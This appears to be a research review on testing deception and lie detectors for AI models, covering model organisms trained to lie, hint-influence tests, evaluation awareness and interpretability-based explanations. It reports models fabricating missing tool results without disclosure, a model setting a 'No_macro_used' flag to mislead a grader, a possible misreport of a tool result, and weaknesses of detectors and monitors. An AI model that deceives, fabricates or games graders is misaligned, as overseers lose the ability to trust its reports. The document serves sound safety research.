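Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test such a detector. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Behavior can reliably mislead without being strategic. For example, an opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. Likewise, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be reacting to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

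One way to tell a reflex from a strategy is to change what the other party seems to believe. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly skeptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. A researcher could similarly have Alice tell the model that she has already looked up the answer. If the model is trying to mislead her, rather than reacting to her name, it now has a reason to change its approach.

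Researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a role to play, which makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described itself snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze, as if it were writing a short story, so it may have been writing a character's lie rather than trying to deceive anyone.

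A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make it drop the claim. But after the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always called itself Gemini again when asked to stop role-playing. So Gemini may sincerely believe it is Qwen when it says so, and a researcher who labeled the claim a lie because the model says otherwise in other conversations could be wrong.

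The rest of a reply occasionally helps show whether a wrong answer was meant to deceive. In an early version of one dataset, a prompt contained a question about viruses, a statement that the right answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter, then added that its response was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. Since it disclosed this, it was probably not trying to fool the user.

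### Finding out what a model believes

Lying is somewhat easier to test for than strategic deception because it can be defined without an intention to mislead. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, counts a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. Applying this definition still requires evidence of what the model believes. The study examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that these models believe the opposite of what they say. For example, a model trained to deny knowing a secret may have learned only to make the denial.

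They therefore trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before replying, and kept only runs where the reasoning clearly expressed the hidden belief. One of these organisms believes that its user is a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To check that the belief affected more than the denials, the researchers gave it tasks such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. It wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. On new tasks of this kind, the gender organisms acted on the belief 60% of the time when built on the older Qwen model and 78% when built on the newer one.

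The next table shows how three lie detectors did on these organisms and on ordinary models prompted to lie about trivia. The first is a probe that reads activations throughout the reply. The second reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?" The third uses only the probabilities of yes and no as answers to 50 unrelated questions. All figures are medians.

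| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, as its AUC shows, but its alarm threshold was the problem. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and at that level the probe did hardly better than chance on trained lies. The second probe scored 0.85 when a system prompt, rather than training, produced the gender behavior, so the training itself probably lowered its score. The other two detectors did badly even when a prompt produced the behavior.

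A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82, but the researchers had chosen cases in which the reasoning reveals the belief. Cooney and colleagues call the problem circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build lies that are detectable in at least one setting. Smith and colleagues point out that labels taken from written reasoning can't show whether a detector would catch deception that the model never writes down.

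None of these detectors was a verbalizer, but a verbalizer would have the same unfair advantage as the language model. Before replying, the model writes in its reasoning that it should deny knowing the user's gender, so a verbalizer given an activation from the reply could pass by summarizing that sentence. Tests of explanations on these organisms should therefore include a simulator that reads the reasoning, to see whether the explanations add anything.

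### Running the case again without the cue

What caused a model's answer is easier to establish than what the model believes. If a model answers D when the prompt contains a hint pointing to D, and B when the hint is removed, the hint caused the change. The simulator doesn't see the second run, which supplies the label. An explanation that names the hint as the cause in effect predicts that removing the hint will change the answer.

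Removing the hint doesn't reveal the model's intention, though. The model might have chosen D because it trusted the source of the hint, because it wanted to please the user, or because it tends to repeat whatever letter it has just read. In all three cases, its answer would change when the hint disappeared. Similarly, if a model does worse on a test only when told that a high score will delay its release, that statement caused the drop, but the model may have read it as an instruction to do badly.

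Denamganaï used a second run of this kind to label the hint experiment, in which a probe succeeded and the explanations failed. For Qwen2.5-7B, it worked as follows:

1. The model answers 200 multiple-choice questions, half from a general-knowledge test called MMLU and half from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. It replies with a single letter and no written reasoning.
2. It answers each question again with each of four hints: a professor's opinion, metadata that lists the answer, a grading function the model supposedly can't see, and a message about unauthorized access to the answer.
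3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the prompt is "usable", and the true account is that the hint drove the answer. There were 194 such prompts.
4. Each usable prompt gets a control, in which the same hint points to the answer the model gave without any hint. The model almost always keeps that answer, so the true account is that the answer is its own.
5. A reader receives an explanation, an activation or the transcript, and has to choose between the two accounts.

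In one example, the right answer is A, but the model answers B without a hint. When a hint says that a professor favors D, the model switches to D, so the prompt is usable because the hint changed the answer. A hint favoring B serves as a control, since the model answers B with or without it. The two transcripts look much the same because in each one a hint names a letter and the model is about to write that letter.

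A reader who knows the subject can do well here while knowing nothing about Qwen. In usable prompts the hint always points to a wrong option, whereas in controls it points to the model's own answer, which is usually right. One can therefore blame the hint whenever it points to a wrong option. If the model's own answer is right in a share $p$ of the controls, this rule gets every usable prompt right and a share $p$ of the controls, for a score of

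$$\frac{1+p}{2}$$

On the MMLU questions the rule scored 0.82, which corresponds to $p = 0.64$.

Denamganaï removes the shortcut by scoring two smaller sets separately. The first contains all the usable prompts but only the controls where the model's own answer was wrong. Every hint in this set is wrong, so the rule always attributes the answer to the hint and scores 0.5 when the two classes are weighted equally. However, these controls may be harder than the usable prompts because they come only from questions the model got wrong by itself. The second set evens out the difficulty by limiting both usable prompts and controls to questions the model got wrong without a hint.

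Neither explanations nor activations gave a gain of more than 8% on either set, for either subject model. For Qwen, the 8% gain came from a small model that judges whether one text implies another, and it could be due to chance. A full language model reading the same explanations gained nothing. With the transcript, it gained 17% on the first of the smaller sets for Qwen, but only 4% for Gemma-3-12B. Denamganaï suggests that it used the question and the hint to judge how likely the subject model was to agree.

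The probe's AUC of 0.73 on MMLU is lower than the shortcut's 0.82, so the probe might simply have learned to recognize when the hint pointed to a wrong answer. That wouldn't help on the MMLU questions that the model got wrong without a hint, yet the probe scored 0.84 on those. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.67 to 0.96, but it excludes chance. The activation therefore did contain some information about the hint's role, although the probe, unlike the general readers, had labeled examples to learn from.

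The explanations also failed an easier test, in which readers had to identify which of the four kinds of hint the prompt contained. The kind of hint is plain from the transcript, but readers given Qwen's explanations or activations closed at most 2% of the gap to a perfect score. The explanations described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. They might have mentioned the hint if Denamganaï had taken activations from the hint itself, but that would show only that the model had read it.

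### Hint tests that are easier to pass

Huang and colleagues got much more encouraging results when they tested whether explanations reveal the use of a hint. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each prime number from the 9,950th to the 9,999th and confirmed that it couldn't answer correctly. Then they put each answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut", and the model answered correctly. When they asked Llama whether it had used any shortcuts, it tended to make up a mathematical trick. Explanations from the Predictive Concept Decoder and LatentQA mentioned the hint far more often than Llama's own. The best results came from the decoder when it could read the full activations instead of a short list of concepts.

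The labels in this test are very reliable, because a model that can't work out the answer must have got it from the hint. But the test includes only cases where the model used a hint, so a decoder that always answered "yes, it used the secret shortcut" would get a perfect score. The question also asks directly about shortcuts, and the activations come from a message containing the words "top-secret shortcut". The decoders may therefore have reported what the message said without detecting what the model did with it. One of LatentQA's responses was just that the answer "was given in the question". Adding primes the model already knows, with the same hint attached, would show whether a decoder can detect if the hint affected the model's answer.

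*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a harder version of this test. Qwen3-8B reads 30 questions in which a black square marks the right option, then a final question in which the square marks a wrong one. Bazzani and Mossing use only cases where the model gets the final question wrong. They count the mark as influencing the model if it picks the marked option but would have answered correctly without the mark, and as not influencing it if it gives the same wrong answer either way. They ran each final question five times with the mark and five times without, dropped questions where the model didn't give the same answer in at least four of five runs in each condition, and kept 438 cases of each type, matched for difficulty.

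| Test | Model's behavior without the hint | Cases where the hint made no difference | What the reader or decoder works from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denamganaï | Gives another answer | Yes, with the hint on the model's own answer | Explanation just before the answer |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Answers correctly | Yes, with the same wrong answer either way | Explanation at the last black square, plus 48 labeled examples |
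| Huang and colleagues | Can't answer | None | Activations from the message with the hint, and a direct question |

The labeled examples in the middle row give the reader some of the probe's advantage, because the reader can learn which phrases tend to accompany influenced answers even if no explanation names the hint as a cause. Results still stayed flat after the first 100 rounds of NLA training. The shortcut that worked on Denamganaï's full set fails here because every answer in the test is wrong.

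In their jailbreak test, which had a 50% detection rate on the dream attack, Huang and colleagues avoid a leading question by asking what the assistant is thinking about right now. But the harmful action is part of the disguised request, so a decoder that only recognized the topic could pass. The researchers also tried three wordings for each method and each jailbreak and kept the best result, which raises every method's scores. A fairer test of whether the decoder can predict what the model will do would add prompts that cover the same topics but lead to harmless responses, such as one about a dream in which somebody defuses a bomb.

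### Made-up results that the model doesn't disclose

Bazzani and Mossing also built a test closer to everyday dishonesty. Qwen3-8B has to look up an identifier, a citation or the status of something, but the tool it needs is broken. In some of the 62 scenarios, it reliably makes up the missing value without saying so. The researchers collected explanations of activations around the invented value, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated how clearly each one indicated a fabrication, from 0 to 10. An explanation counted if it scored 7 or more, and those that did contained phrases such as "mock license records".

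The label is reliable here too, because Qwen had no way to find the real value. Only about 1% of explanations from transcripts without a fabrication scored as high, so the verbalizer wasn't reporting fabrication in every transcript. But results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the test to compare NLAs.

It's less clear that the phrase "mock license records" shows that Qwen knew it was being untruthful. An invented license number may look like the placeholders in software documentation, and the model or the verbalizer could have responded to that resemblance. A useful control would be to ask Qwen openly for sample records. Nobody would be deceived, but the explanations should mention mock data just as often. If they mentioned concealment or a broken tool only in the original scenarios, that would be better evidence of dishonesty than the word "mock".

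### Suspicion that the model doesn't put into words

Nobody can observe a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested, so running the model a second time cannot provide the right label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should make the belief stronger or weaker in Claude Opus 4.6, and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly.

They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each, and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time. Still, counting any of 50 makes the measure sensitive to rare mistakes. If a share $q$ of explanations wrongly mention a test, and the mistakes are independent, the share of transcripts that wrongly count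 as aware is

$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

This is about 5% if one explanation in a thousand is wrong, and 39% if one in a hundred is.

The first manipulation compared seven alignment tests and nine capability tests with real use. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, two (4%) counted as showing awareness of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this rate as a rough noise level. Measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said that it suspected a test. With 50 coding transcripts, the true noise level could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate only slightly above 5% is weak evidence of awareness by itself.

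For the second manipulation, the researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt, then added the difference to the model's activations or subtracted it. Measured awareness rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations. For the third, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just run a sample in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

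Šekrst and Geld accept that the explanations track some difference between tests and real use, but object that they may not be tracking a belief about being tested. A state representing how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way. Some of the excerpts counted as showing awareness support this objection. One mentions "MMLU-style question conventions" and another a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a test of graduate-level science). A model can recognize an exam question without believing that it is being tested, since students often paste such questions into chatbots.

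The second manipulation partly answers this, because the two prompts differed in whether they announced a test, not in how artificial they looked. But the announcement may only have added testing as a topic in the activations, much as researchers can add "oceans", and the verbalizer would then mention it whatever the model believed. A more informative experiment would vary how artificial a prompt looks separately from whether the model believes it is a test. Real exam questions from students look artificial but aren't tests of the model. A realistic work request could come with a credible sign that it is a test, such as a leaked note from the evaluators. If the explanations mention testing for the students' questions but not for the work request, they are tracking format. Researchers could also rewrite the transcripts to be more realistic. If the suspicion affects behavior, the model's behavior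 should then change more on transcripts where the explanations mentioned a test than on the others.

The measure can also miss openly stated suspicion. On the blackmail evaluation, suspicion of a test appeared more often in the model's responses than in the explanations. The responses run to thousands of tokens, so a random sample of 50 tokens can easily miss the passage that states the suspicion. But even explanations of tokens right next to that passage didn't mention a test. A model may therefore have been suspicious even if the measure found no awareness in its transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A result of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

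The researchers point out that asking the model afterward whether the conversation was a test has a drawback even if the model answers honestly, because the question may prompt it to put together clues it hadn't connected while responding.

### When an explanation mentions deception

During training, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had to write a script without macros. It used one anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described this as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task, although the model had written nothing about a grader. That interpretation is plausible because the variable gives false information about the script and has no other obvious purpose.

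In the rigged-tool case, the tool returned 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct sum, 491, without mentioning the tool's result. According to the system prompt, users couldn't see the tool's output, but the model had to report results accurately. The explanation at the answer had similar wording, with mentions of deception and an awareness that something was incorrect. An auditor who read only that explanation could easily be misled into concluding that the model had knowingly misreported a result to a user who couldn't check it.

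Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded instead that the model was registering the mismatch and had not planned to deceive, because references to deception appeared only at the misreported answer and not at the tokens before it. They then checked with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output. With these graphs, they traced 491 to the model's own calculation, finding that features for numbers ending in 91 outweighed the feature for 92 at the tool's output.

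The graphs are good evidence of where 491 came from. The timing is weaker evidence, because on the blackmail evaluation the explanations also omitted a suspicion that the model had just written down. Neither finding explains why the model didn't mention the conflict.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to confirm explanations with other methods is sound only where people need it least. Researchers can trace a sum through a model, but they have no comparable check for a hidden intention to deceive. More runs could help a little. If the tool returns 491 and the explanations still mention deception, the mismatch is not the cause of that wording. If the model points out the conflict when the user can see the tool's output, then its omission in the original run depended on the user being unable to check, which is what one would expect if the model was hiding something. If it still doesn't mention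 the conflict, it may just be relying on its own arithmetic.
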